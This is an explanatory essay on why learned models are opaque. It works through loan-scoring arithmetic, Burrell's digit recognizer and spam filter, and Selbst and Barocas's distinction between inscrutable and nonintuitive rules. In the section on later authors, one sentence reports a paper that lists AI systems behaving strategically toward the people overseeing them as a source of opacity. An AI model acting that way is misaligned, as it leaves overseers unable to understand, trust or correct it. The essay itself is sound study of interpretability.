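# Why machine learning models are opaque: human and machine perception, and model size

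## What it means for a learned model to be opaque

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behavior from examples instead of from instructions that someone wrote. Lenders use such models to score applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots run on very large ones. A model is opaque to a person who cannot tell how or why it reached its output. The reason can be that the owner keeps the model secret, or that the person never learned to read code. Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, lists both and adds a third form of opacity that comes from the way the models work. Because of this third form, even people who built a model and can print out every number in it may be unable to tell why it refused one applicant and approved the next.

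People commonly give two explanations for why a learned model is opaque. One is that the model uses features (measurable properties of its input) that do not match the categories in which people perceive and reason. The other is that the model is too big for anyone to follow. People easily confuse the two because both tend to be true of the models that puzzle them most.

### How training produces a model

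Take a lender that looks at two facts about each applicant, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars. These are the model's input features. A simple model multiplies each by a number and adds a constant:

score = −1 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt

The lender approves anyone whose score is above zero. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 15 scores 0.5 and gets the loan. With a debt of 25, the score is −0.5 and the lender refuses. The two multipliers are weights, and together with the constant they make up the model's three parameters. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can also see that a thousand dollars of debt cancels two thousand dollars of income.

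Nobody chooses those three numbers. *Neural networks*, a lesson in Google's machine learning course, starts from an equation of this form with random values. *Neural Networks*, a set of teaching notes from UVA Research Computing, describes the next step, in which a "loss" function measures the model's overall error and the training procedure works backwards from that error to better weights.

Suppose training has reached the rule above, and the lender's records show that the applicant who scored 0.5 defaulted. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns the score into a probability of repayment, here 62 percent. The model therefore gave default a probability of only 38 percent, and a common loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.97. In the next step, the training procedure calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss. With a small change, the weight on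 income drops from 0.05 to about 0.046, the weight on debt moves from −0.10 to about −0.101, and the predicted chance of repayment falls to 57 percent. The procedure then moves to the next borrower, and it goes through the records repeatedly until the loss stops falling.

That arithmetic contains nothing about why people default. As Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the usual objective is only to minimize error, and a rule that tracks mere correlations can do that very well. A later version of the paper gives the example of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image model trained on them might label everything orange a basketball and score well even on photographs held back for testing. Developers can include other goals in the loss. Lasso regression, for instance, adds a penalty that drives many weights to exactly zero, which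 leaves a shorter formula. Chatbot developers also reward answers that people prefer, but that reward is for the answer, not for workings that a person could read.

A neural network places a layer of intermediate calculations, the hidden layer, between the inputs and the score. Each unit in it, or "neuron", computes its own weighted sum and, in a common design, outputs zero if the sum is negative. Suppose one neuron in the loan model computes income − 2 × debt − 20. For the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 15, the result is 10, and another thousand dollars of income raises it to 11. With a debt of 25, the sum is −10, so the neuron outputs zero, and another thousand dollars of income, or even nine thousand, leaves it there. "How much does income count?" no longer has a single answer because the two inputs interact, meaning that the effect of income depends on debt.

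The neuron's output is itself a feature learned in training. This one has a fairly natural name, something like "income to spare after debt", but training does not require features to have names. Some features are easy to describe. In image models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

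If the lender instead uses a hundred facts about each applicant and the network has fifty hidden neurons, the model has 5,101 parameters. The hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, any of which might interact. For a given applicant, each hidden neuron is either active or at zero, which allows up to 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion. Within each combination, the model reduces to its own linear rule of the kind printed above. This model is tiny by current standards. The networks that OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) aims to explain have billions of weights.

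If a programmer wrote the lender's policy by hand, the code would name its quantities, split the work into steps and include comments, because another programmer would have to read and change it. One line might reject anyone whose debt exceeds 40 percent of income, with a comment recording who set the limit and when. These features do not lower the training loss, so training does not tend to produce them. OpenAI says that developers design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge.

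Hand-written code can also be hard to understand. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes climate models that programmers hold together with "kludges", local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in theory. These fixes can pile up until it is hard to tell what algorithm the whole program carries out. Still, somebody added each kludge to fix a problem, whereas nobody chose the weight of 0.046 in the loan rule, which resulted from a series of small corrections.

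### Opaque to whom

The most frequently cited definitions come from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it matters for knowing or justifying the result. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements.

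Both definitions depend on the person trying to understand the process as well as on the process itself. The three-number loan rule is opaque to an applicant who has only a refusal letter, but stops being opaque to her when the lender shows her the formula. In this sense nearly everything is opaque to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives the example of how books are bound. What counts as relevant also varies from person to person. Humphreys observes that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that people have different interests in the same model and often share no standard for what they ought to know about it.

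Purpose matters for the same reason. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque model as long as other methods provide independent checks on its results. Such checks may satisfy an astronomer who wants a trustworthy picture, but not the refused applicant, who wants to know what to change before applying again.

Essential opacity is also relative, but to every agent with the same nature rather than to one person. Humphreys bases it on the speed and complexity of the computations in most simulations, which people can't retrace or grasp even when working in teams. Creel objects to the appeal to speed, and the objection looks right. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, yet a person can work through it afterwards. If speed doesn't count, the claim has to rest on complexity. Greif adds that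 opacity is essential only as far as people have no realistic means of getting past their limits, and better tools could change that. San Pedro García (2024), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, would make opacity a matter of degree throughout. That suits learned models better than a strict test, which would class a network with one mysterious neuron as opaque, the same as a network with a million.

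Lipton offers a more concrete test, *simulatability*. A model passes if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to reach the prediction. The linear loan rule takes a few seconds. The network with a hundred inputs needs 5,050 multiplications, which would take fourteen hours for one applicant at ten seconds each. At that rate, a model with a billion weights, each used once, would take more than three hundred years.

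Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective but argues that human limits keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. An auditor with a free week and an applicant on a lunch break will disagree about whether fourteen hours is reasonable, but they will agree that three centuries is not. Lipton also concludes, contrary to common opinion, that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of interpretable model types, caps the depth of its standard decision trees for this reason.

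Simulatability is an incomplete test of transparency, however. Somebody who finished the fourteen hours of multiplication would have the score but might understand no better than before why it came out that way. In a discussion of *One way to think about ML transparency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant objects that a person with enough scratch paper and time can simulate any algorithm, and proposes compressibility as a better criterion. On that view, a model is transparent if there is a shorter account of it that a person could remember without looking at the weights.

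### Three meanings of size

That exchange depends on what "size" means. The word usually refers to the number of parameters, but it can also refer to the number of inputs or the length of the explanation a person would have to follow.

For most purposes, a network with two inputs and a thousand hidden neurons is easier to understand than a linear rule with a thousand inputs, even though the network has more parameters. The linear rule has 1,001 parameters and no interactions between inputs. The network has 4,001 parameters, but if its inputs are income and debt, one chart can show everything it does, with income on one axis, debt on the other, and the approved region shaded.

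The length of an explanation can differ just as much from the number of parameters. A decision tree makes predictions through a chain of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answer. A full tree twenty questions deep contains more than a million questions, but only twenty apply to any one applicant. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one for the whole model and one for the computation behind a single prediction. A refused applicant may need only the twenty questions, while a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats everyone needs the whole tree.

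OpenAI trained neural language models in which the great majority of weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had a few dozen connections instead of thousands. The researchers then cut each model down to the smallest part, or "circuit", that could still perform a given simple task. One task was to close a string of Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A circuit for it used two neurons and a handful of other components, and its method is easy to follow. It detects which mark opened the string, then copies that mark at the end. Making the models both bigger and sparser made them more capable and their circuits simpler. At a fixed size, however, sparseness makes a model less capable, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports difficulty in keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The tasks were also very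 easy. Still, the result shows that a larger parameter count does not by itself mean a longer explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

According to the size explanation, which Sarkar states in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, intelligent systems will get harder to explain, perhaps intractably so, as models grow in size and complexity. If size causes opacity, small models should be clear, and shrinking a model should make it easier to understand.

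If mismatch is the cause, some small models should stay puzzling and some large ones should be partly readable. Suppose the lender's two-input rule used income and the minute of the hour at which the application arrived, and predicted repayment well. The score would be easy to compute, but nobody could say why the rule worked. A scorecard with five thousand entries, each a familiar fact such as a missed payment, is far too long to keep in mind, but a person can understand any single entry. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas call the first problem nonintuitiveness and the second inscrutability.

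Lipton's test of decomposability concerns mismatch, while simulatability concerns size. A model is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation in it has an intuitive explanation. This excludes models of any size that use anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. A model that passes the test can still be misread. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who sees only that weight will easily find an explanation for it, but the explanation may be wrong.

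A single small model that no one can understand would refute the claim that size is the only cause of opacity, but size could still make opacity worse. The two causes may also reinforce each other, since a network with more neurons has room for more features that have no name. A fair test therefore has to vary one cause while holding the other steady, and specify which of the three sizes it varies.

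Philosophers can establish by argument which property would be enough to make a model opaque. Experiments with people can measure whether smaller models are easier to follow. Comparing human and machine perception and examining the internals of trained networks can show whether the learned features match human categories. The record of law and practice can show which obstacle people meet when they ask for reasons.

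## Burrell's account: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the way the machine works

Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) deals with systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, credit scores and search engines. People affected by a classification rarely have any concrete idea how it was made, and they may not even know which facts about them went into it. Burrell argues that this opacity has several causes that call for different responses, so she sorts it by cause and looks for a remedy for each. For example, a court can order a company to hand over its code, but the order achieves little if nobody who reads the code can understand it.

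### Secrecy and technical illiteracy

The most familiar cause of opacity is secrecy. Companies and governments hide their algorithms to stop competitors from copying them and outsiders from gaming them, since a spammer who knows which words a filter penalizes will use other words. Burrell also cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who suggests that some firms stay opaque to avoid regulation. The remedy for secrecy is to open the code to scrutiny, by law if necessary. Where publishing the code would ruin the system, Pasquale proposes that a trusted auditor inspect it and keep it secret. Publication doesn't always ruin a system, and Burrell gives the example of SpamAssassin, a spam filter whose code anyone can read.

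Opening the code helps only people who can read it, and most people can't. Burrell calls this "opacity as technical illiteracy". Her remedy is to teach programming and the ways of thinking behind it far more widely, including to journalists and others who inform the public. This is slow, but it doesn't require everyone to learn to code, since an applicant who is refused a loan can get help from someone who can read the code.

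*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2026 paper, objects that "illiteracy" is too narrow a heading for human limits. A model may have so many nodes, weights and connections that even people competent to understand it in principle cannot do so in practice. That is true, but Burrell's account covers those people under a separate heading, so the correction is smaller than it seems.

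### Scale and mismatch

Burrell's remaining cause of opacity is the way machine learning itself works. She attributes this opacity partly to the scale at which models must run to be useful, and partly to a mismatch between mathematical optimization "in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

Each input to a model is a dimension. The loan rule that uses income and debt has two, so each applicant is a point on a flat chart. A spam filter that checks for 1,899 words places each email in a space of 1,899 dimensions, and training adjusts all the weights together until the boundary between spam and other mail produces few errors. People, by contrast, weigh a few considerations at a time and care what each one means.

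Burrell's idea of scale includes the complexity that arises when code and data interact, even though the training code may be short and clear and a person may be able to make sense of the data. She argues that a model simple enough to follow completely is unlikely to be very useful. Engineers also run into limits on computing power, and some of their solutions make models more opaque. Principal component analysis, for instance, replaces the original inputs with a smaller number of weighted blends. A lender could use it to compress a hundred facts about each applicant into ten numbers, each mixing some income, some rent and some years at the current address. The model gets smaller, but a loan officer can no longer say what any of its inputs stand for. Burrell mentions the technique only as a source of added opacity, but it also shows that reducing a model's scale can increase its mismatch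 with human reasoning.

Burrell offers disclosure as a remedy for secrecy and education for lack of expertise, but she has no single remedy for opacity that comes from the way the machine works. Developers can simplify a model by using fewer features. They can also attach a reason to each output, as Gmail did when it told users that a message contained content typical of spam. Researchers can test the outputs for discrimination without understanding the workings. In some critical areas, people can decide not to use machine learning at all. The first two options are meant to make the model clearer, while the last two are ways to limit the harm if it stays opaque.

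### The digit recognizer

Burrell illustrates the argument with two small models from a free online course on Coursera. One recognizes handwritten digits. Its input is an image eight pixels wide and eight high, represented by 64 numbers that each record how dark a pixel is. These feed 25 hidden nodes (the "neurons" of the previous section), which feed ten outputs, one for each digit. Leaving aside the constants, the model has 64 × 25 = 1,600 weights in the first layer and 25 × 10 = 250 in the second, or 1,850 altogether. The version of the exercise in *Machine Learning Online Class* has the same 25 nodes and ten outputs but uses images of 20 by 20 pixels, which brings the total to 10,250. After training, this larger model labels 95.36 percent of its training images correctly.

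Each hidden node converts its weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest output. A person who took ten seconds per multiplication could work through one image in about five hours.

Each hidden node has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be shown as a picture. Burrell arranges the 64 weights in the same eight-by-eight grid as the image and shades each square by its weight, which determines whether ink there raises or lowers the node's total. A person designing the network might make one node detect a horizontal bar near the top, which would help identify 5 and 7, and another detect a closed loop, which would help identify 6, 8 and 9. Pictures of those nodes' weights would resemble a bar and a ring. The 25 pictures in Burrell's paper instead show patches of light and dark with no recognizable shape.

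Training does not specifically favor nodes that detect bars and loops, since any set of 25 nodes that gets the ten outputs right will do. One node might respond to 3s and 8s, and another to 3s and 5s. We have no name for either pair of digits, but an image that activates both nodes is probably a 3. The correction to each node also depends on what the other 24 already contribute, so digit recognition ends up distributed across all 25. Burrell connects this to the kind of problem people use machine learning to solve. Explicit rules for reading handwriting work badly. For example, a rule that a 7 has a bar across the top does not account for slanted bars, curved bars, or the extra stroke that many Europeans put through the middle.

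When Burrell trained the network a second time, the pictures came out different. Training starts from random weights because 25 nodes with identical weights would receive identical corrections at every step and remain copies of one another. A new random start leads to different final weights. Some of the difference is trivial, because swapping two nodes along with their connections doesn't change the output, and 25 nodes can be arranged in more than 10^25 orders. But the patches themselves can also differ, so someone who worked out what the twelfth node detects after one training run might learn nothing about the next.

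The same instability can affect users. *Update Opacity* (2026) discusses a concept Hatherley introduced for cases where successive versions of what seems to be the same system give different outputs for the same input, and the user can't tell why. If the post office retrained its digit recognizer, it might start reading a smudged 4 as a 9. A clerk who had learned when to trust the old version would have to learn this again for the new one, probably without time to investigate. Burrell's typology describes a model at one moment, so it has no separate category for this.

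Burrell's pictures are weaker evidence than they look, however. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a page in the documentation of the popular software library scikit-learn, plots the same kind of picture for a similar digit network. It warns that weights may look unstructured because the network isn't using some of them, and that very large weights may be a sign of poor training settings. It also notes that its example trains only briefly to save time, and that longer training would give much smoother patterns. The Coursera exercise stops after 50 rounds, while the loss is still falling (from 0.4774 to 0.4749 in the last round), and a comment in the code suggests that students try training for longer. If Burrell kept that setting, stopping early may explain some of the apparent lack of pattern, though smoother patterns would not necessarily look like bars or loops. Image networks with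 more layers do learn to detect edges and simple shapes, so a single layer of 25 nodes isn't representative of neural networks in general.

### The spam filter

Burrell's other model is a linear rule like the loan formula, with one weight for each of 1,899 words and no hidden nodes. It shows the mismatch more clearly because little else about the model could make it hard to understand.

*Programming Exercise 6*, the course handout, explains how students build the spam filter. The emails come from the SpamAssassin project's public collection. A program converts each email to lower case, replaces every web address, number and sum of money with a marker for its type, and trims word endings so that "discounts" and "discounted" both become "discount". The vocabulary contains every word that occurs at least a hundred times in the collection. Each email then becomes a list of 1,899 ones and zeros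 that records which of these words are present. The list doesn't record word order or repetition, so the entry for "click" is the same whether the word appears once or nine times. Training on 4,000 emails produces the weights, and the finished filter classifies 98.5 percent of 1,000 test emails correctly.

In Burrell's version, "our" has a weight of 0.500810, "click" has 0.464474, and "Nigeria" has −0.001861. A positive weight counts toward spam. Suppose a photographer sends out a message with just three words in it, "Click: Our Nigeria". The total is

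0.500810 + 0.464474 − 0.001861 = 0.963423

and it would be the same for "Nigeria, our click". Whether this makes the message spam is impossible to say, because Burrell's paper gives no threshold. The course handout explains that the training software also learns a constant, which the filter adds to the sum of the weights. If the result is above zero, the message is spam. With a constant of −0.5, the photographer's message would go to the spam folder, and with a constant of −1.5 it would reach the inbox. Even with all 1,899 weights in print, a reader would still be one number short of a working model.

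Burrell was interested in the "Nigerian 419" scam, in which a stranger claims to control a fortune and asks for help in moving it. She had some background in the subject, and her Data & Society profile page, *Jenna Burrell*, lists her book about young people in the internet cafes of urban Ghana. Most readers would expect "Nigeria" to be among the strongest signs of spam, but its weight is about 270 times smaller than that of "our" and counts slightly against spam. Rarity is not an obvious explanation, since the word had to occur at least a hundred times to make the list, although a few long letters could account for many of those occurrences. More likely, other words in the same letters already mark them as spam. As with the vaccination weight in the flu model, the weight on one input depends on which other inputs the model includes.

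Burrell then ran a scam email of this kind through the filter, which classified it as spam. When she removed the references to money and the word "please", the filter classified it as not spam. The email still contained the stranger, the fortune and the appeal for help, so a human reader would have been just as suspicious. The classification changed because the removed words had added to the email's spam score. The course handout lists "dollar", "pleas" (the trimmed form of "please") and the marker for a sum of money among the fifteen words that count most toward spam.

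Burrell suggests that people recognize spam by genre. They know the fake message from a bank, the sales pitch for pills and the letter from a stranger with a fortune, and they know what the sender of each one wants. The filter uses what computer scientists call a "bag of words", a record of which words a message contains, without their arrangement. Burrell tried to explain the filter's top words by the strategy of the messages they came from, but concluded that the filter does not work this way.

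The handout's list shows why the attempt is tempting. "Click", "guarante", "visit" and "price" sound like a salesman's words, and a reader who starts with those will soon find an explanation for "our" as well. "Will" and "most" are harder to explain. "Nbsp" is left over from the code that formats web pages, and "basenumb" is probably what remains of "base64", a way of encoding email attachments, after the program replaced the digits and trimmed the ending. A programmer can work that out, but most other people would see gibberish. So even in this small example, technical illiteracy and mismatch overlap, and how much of the list is puzzling depends on who is reading it.

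Burrell warns that a short list of top words gives an incomplete understanding at best and may be false reassurance. The sample email in the handout contains 45 of the 1,899 words. If one of the 45 words in an email were "our" and each of the other 44 had a weight of −0.012, those 44 would together contribute −0.528. That would more than cancel "our", but none of them would appear on a list of the strongest words. The handout's list also omits every word that counts against spam. Somebody who reads it and agrees that "click" and "price" suggest spam will feel that the filter makes sense, without being able to predict what it will do with the next email.

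*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) is more hopeful. It accepts Burrell's three causes and argues that building explanations into a decision system can address both technical illiteracy and the difference between machine processing and human reasoning. It says that secrecy can be hard to solve and that sometimes people may not want to solve it. The spam filter example suggests that explanations will work better against technical illiteracy than against the difference in reasoning. Readers can understand a plain sentence without understanding code, but if the true reason for a classification is the sum of 45 small numbers, the sentence has to leave most of that reason out.

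### How much the examples prove

Both models are small enough to check by hand. Checking one email means adding about 45 numbers, which takes a few minutes, and checking one digit takes an afternoon. If people still find these models puzzling, scale can't be the main reason, so Burrell's demonstrations are good evidence that mismatch produces opacity but almost no evidence that scale does. For scale, she relies on an argument about what useful models require. The spam filter gives that argument little support, because it has only 1,899 weights and is already fairly useful, making 15 mistakes in a thousand emails. However, the course handout says that filters in practice often use 10,000 to 50,000 words.

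*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) challenges that argument because the organization that makes the decisions also chooses the algorithm, and so controls how much of this opacity there is. The paper adds that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, and that organizations can often make useful disclosures even about models that nobody can explain. An opaque model may also help its owner avoid accountability. A lender could choose a neural network over a scorecard that predicts repayment almost as well, then tell a refused applicant that the technology does not allow an explanation. Under Burrell's scheme, this would look like opacity that comes from the way machine learning works, but it serves the same purpose as secrecy. Regulators can use Burrell's causes to decide what to look for, but a company can choose which cause to claim. The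 paper concludes that nobody should take such claims at face value, which seems right.

The mismatch also appears in different places in the two examples. In the digit recognizer, the puzzling features are the ones that the hidden nodes learned, and they have no names. In the spam filter, people chose the features, and nearly all of them are ordinary words, but a reader can't find a reason for the weights. Someone who only wants to know how the filter reached its output can watch it add up some numbers, and could fairly say that it isn't opaque. The addition doesn't explain, though, why "our" should count for so much more than "Nigeria".

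Burrell concedes that people can't explain how they recognize a handwritten digit either. If asked why they see a 7, they mention the bar and the slanting stroke, but their brains may not have worked through a list of strokes. The bars and loops missing from her pictures may be part of how people justify a reading rather than how they arrive at it.

This narrows her claim but doesn't refute it. She shows a mismatch between the network's features and the categories people use to explain their judgments, whether or not they used those categories to reach them. The categories still matter because people share them. Two clerks who disagree about a handwritten digit can argue about whether it has a top stroke, but they can't argue that way about a patch of light and dark weights. A post office can manage without such arguments, but an applicant who wants to contest a loan decision needs to be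 able to make them.

### What later authors kept and changed

Burrell's principle that different causes need different remedies has lasted better than her list of causes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the principle to AI governance and identifies six kinds of opacity. Secrecy carries over as "proprietary" opacity. Technical illiteracy corresponds to two kinds, complexity and epistemic opacity, because both come from a gap between what specialists know and what institutions can review. The other three have sources outside Burrell's scheme: standards bodies translating broad norms into technical rules, companies regulating themselves, and AI systems behaving strategically toward the people overseeing them, which a spam filter does not do.

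*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) divides opacity differently. It calls opacity "shallow" when it comes from power structures and "standard" when it comes from the method of processing. These roughly correspond to Burrell's secrecy and her opacity of machine learning. "Deep" opacity concerns what information the data contain and whether the answer would still hold given new methods or additional data. Burrell has no equivalent, because she asks why a given model produced a given output. A person who hands over data that look harmless today may want to know what somebody could infer from the data in five years, and examining the current model would not tell them. The paper's proposed remedy is to stop using identifiable data altogether and to be open about data sources, processes and the parties involved.

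Burrell has moved toward questions of power. Until recently she was director of research at Data & Society, and before that she co-directed a group on algorithmic fairness and opacity at the University of California, Berkeley. Data & Society describes her current interest as protecting human control and autonomy and making technology more democratic. One of her later papers is titled *Automated Decision-Making as Domination*.

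Later authors are least consistent in how they handle her pairing of scale with mismatch. Doboszewski and Elder summarize it as "scale and complexity" and leave out the mismatch. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, keeps only the mismatch, which it calls "opacity as cognitive mismatch", meaning that no explanation of the system's reasoning fits within human understanding. A reader who knew only the first summary would expect smaller models to solve the problem, while a reader who knew only the second would expect a small model to stay opaque until somebody found a way to put its workings into human terms. Burrell's paper gives some support to both views because it doesn't separate scale from mismatch enough to show how much each contributes. Selbst and Barocas later separated them, as inscrutability and nonintuitiveness.

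## Selbst and Barocas's account: rules too complex to follow, and rules that make no sense

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapt Burrell's typology to the legal question of how anyone can judge whether a model's way of deciding is justified. They keep secrecy and lack of expertise as categories but argue that neither is unique to machine learning. They divide the rest into two problems. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too complex to follow, and *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but can't find a sensible explanation for why they hold. Most calls for explainable AI treat these as a single problem, but they warn that solving the first may do nothing to solve the second.

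### Secrecy and expertise are older problems

Secrecy covers two complaints. People may not know that a scoring system exists, or they may know that it exists but not how it works. Selbst and Barocas use "opacity" only for the second, a much narrower use than Burrell's. The first complaint goes back at least to 1973, when a US government committee wrote that there must be no system of records about people "whose very existence is secret". The second can arise without machine learning. A bank that worked out its lending rules by hand would have the same reasons to hide them as one that used machine learning, and a loan officer can refuse an applicant without saying why. Source code takes training to read, but so do other records, such as medical charts.

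This shows that the two problems are old, but their age doesn't make them less serious. When a trade secret keeps an applicant from learning how a decision about her was made, it doesn't help her that applicants could have faced the same obstacle decades ago.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) agrees that these worries are not unique to computers, but argues that machine learning is distinctively complex because its functions may depend on millions of interdependent values. On that view, only inscrutability is new. Selbst and Barocas concede that people have always wanted decisions to rest on sensible rules. They still include nonintuitiveness among machine learning's distinctive problems because people use machine learning to find relationships they would otherwise have missed, so strange rules will turn up more often.

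### Inscrutability and its four properties

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent" that people can't practically inspect them and find them hard to understand. Their test is Lipton's simulatability, which can be complete or partial. Someone who can work out the model's output for any input understands it completely, while someone who can only tell how a change in debt would affect a credit score understands it partially. Four mathematical properties affect how hard a model is to simulate.

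*Linearity* means that the output changes at a steady rate as the input changes. In the simple loan rule, each extra thousand dollars of income adds 0.05 to the score, whether the applicant earns 30 thousand or 90 thousand. If the lender instead squared income in thousands and divided by 100, a raise from 30 to 40 would add 7 points and a raise from 90 to 100 would add 19. Even simple nonlinear operations can mislead people. Few people would guess that someone who starts with one grain of rice and doubles it every day has more than 500 million grains on the thirtieth day.

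*Monotonicity* means that the output moves in only one direction as the input rises. The squared rule is monotonic, since more income always helps, but a real credit score that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980 was not. It gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points to those with six months to about a year and a half, and 27 to those with up to about three and a half years. Applicants had to stay at least seven and a half years to get 39 points again.

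*Continuity* means that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. Taylor's example fails this test too, because an applicant could lose nine points overnight by reaching six months at the same address. A monotonic rule can also be discontinuous. If incomes below $50,000 earn 10 points and all others earn 20, a one-dollar raise can double the points.

*Dimensionality* is the number of variables. If each variable has ten levels, a rule with two variables fits on a chart of 100 squares. With three variables, it needs a block of 1,000 cells, which people can still picture. With eight, it needs 100 million cells, too many to draw. Having many variables is a serious obstacle when they interact. If the rule is a plain sum, the number matters much less, because eight lists of ten entries describe it fully.

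Dimensionality counts inputs, and the other three properties describe the shape of a relationship, so none of the four is the number of parameters. Taylor's residence rule is neither linear, monotonic nor continuous, yet it has only one input and is short enough to fit on an index card, and anyone can apply it without error by reading the card. The four properties therefore describe what makes a model harder to follow, but they don't determine when it becomes inscrutable, which for Selbst and Barocas is when people can no longer simulate it.

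### Nonintuitiveness

The residence rule is easy to read but odd, because it scores a newcomer as highly as somebody who has stayed for seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas use it as an example of complexity, but it illustrates their other property, nonintuitiveness, at least as well. A nonintuitive model rests on statistical relationships that a reader can identify but can't explain. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers using the fruit people eat for breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to them, and police using hairstyles to predict which group in a park will cause trouble.

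Selbst and Barocas distinguish "nonintuitive" from two similar terms. An "unintuitive" result is one that people would not expect but easily understand once somebody explains it. A "counterintuitive" result is the opposite of what people expect. A result is "nonintuitive" when intuitive reasoning about it is not possible. The finding about breakfast fruit and shoes is nonintuitive because hardly anyone has an expectation for it to contradict, and repeating it doesn't make it easier to understand.

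Four invented credit rules show how the two properties combine. Suppose that all four predict default equally well.

| | Has a sensible reason | Has no sensible reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | Subtract 40 points for each payment missed in the past year. | Subtract 15 points if the applicant's street number ends in 7. |
| **Too complex to read** | A network with thousands of interacting inputs that, in effect, picks out people who take new loans to repay old ones. | A network of the same size that, in effect, picks out certain combinations of street number, first initial and time of day. |

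Anyone can tell the two rules in the top row apart. A loan officer given printouts of the weights for the two rules in the bottom row couldn't tell which was which. This is why Selbst and Barocas hold that people must be able to read a model before they can ask whether it makes sense. A model they can read may still make no sense, as the street-number rule shows. If one part of a model has an effect that doesn't depend on the rest, people can judge that part without reading the whole model.

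### How people judge a rule they can read

A description of a model describes its rules but not the reasons for them, and people need some idea of those reasons to decide whether the rules are justified. According to Selbst and Barocas, people supply the reasons from intuition, usually without noticing. Selbst and Barocas use "intuition" to mean anything from common sense to a specialist's knowledge of the field. They discuss two well-known cases in which relying on intuition worked.

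The first began in the mid-1990s, when a large US project trained several kinds of models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, they scored 0.86 on a measure of ranking where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression, a linear method, scored 0.77. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia.

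Most doctors would object to that rule, but the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have denied them the treatment that kept their death rate low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to fix this error, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other errors the networks had learned. Pregnant patients, for example, might also have received aggressive care and so looked low-risk in the records. The researchers used logistic regression instead, where anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

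Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 patients and fitted a model that adds up the contributions from 56 graphs, one for each of 46 features and ten for pairs of features. It also learned the asthma pattern. Because the contributions are added, a doctor can judge the asthma graph and delete or redraw it without understanding the other 55.

The other case involves photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that approximates the original model on similar inputs. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Selbst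 and Barocas write that LIME's inventors discovered a deep-learning model relying on snow, but Ribeiro and colleagues had made the classifier bad on purpose.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted it to work in the real world, and twelve mentioned snow or the background as something it might use. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each photograph that had most affected the prediction, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for part of the change, though probably not most of it.

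People can also use their intuition to improve a model. In another of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, a classifier that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right on 94 percent of test messages from its original collection but only 57.3 percent of new web pages. It had relied on features peculiar to that collection, such as authors' names. Online workers with no training in machine learning read explanations of its predictions and marked the words that seemed irrelevant to religion. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and passed the new version to other workers for another round. Three rounds took just under eleven minutes of work per finished classifier, and the retrained versions did much better on the web pages.

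### Patterns that are strange and true

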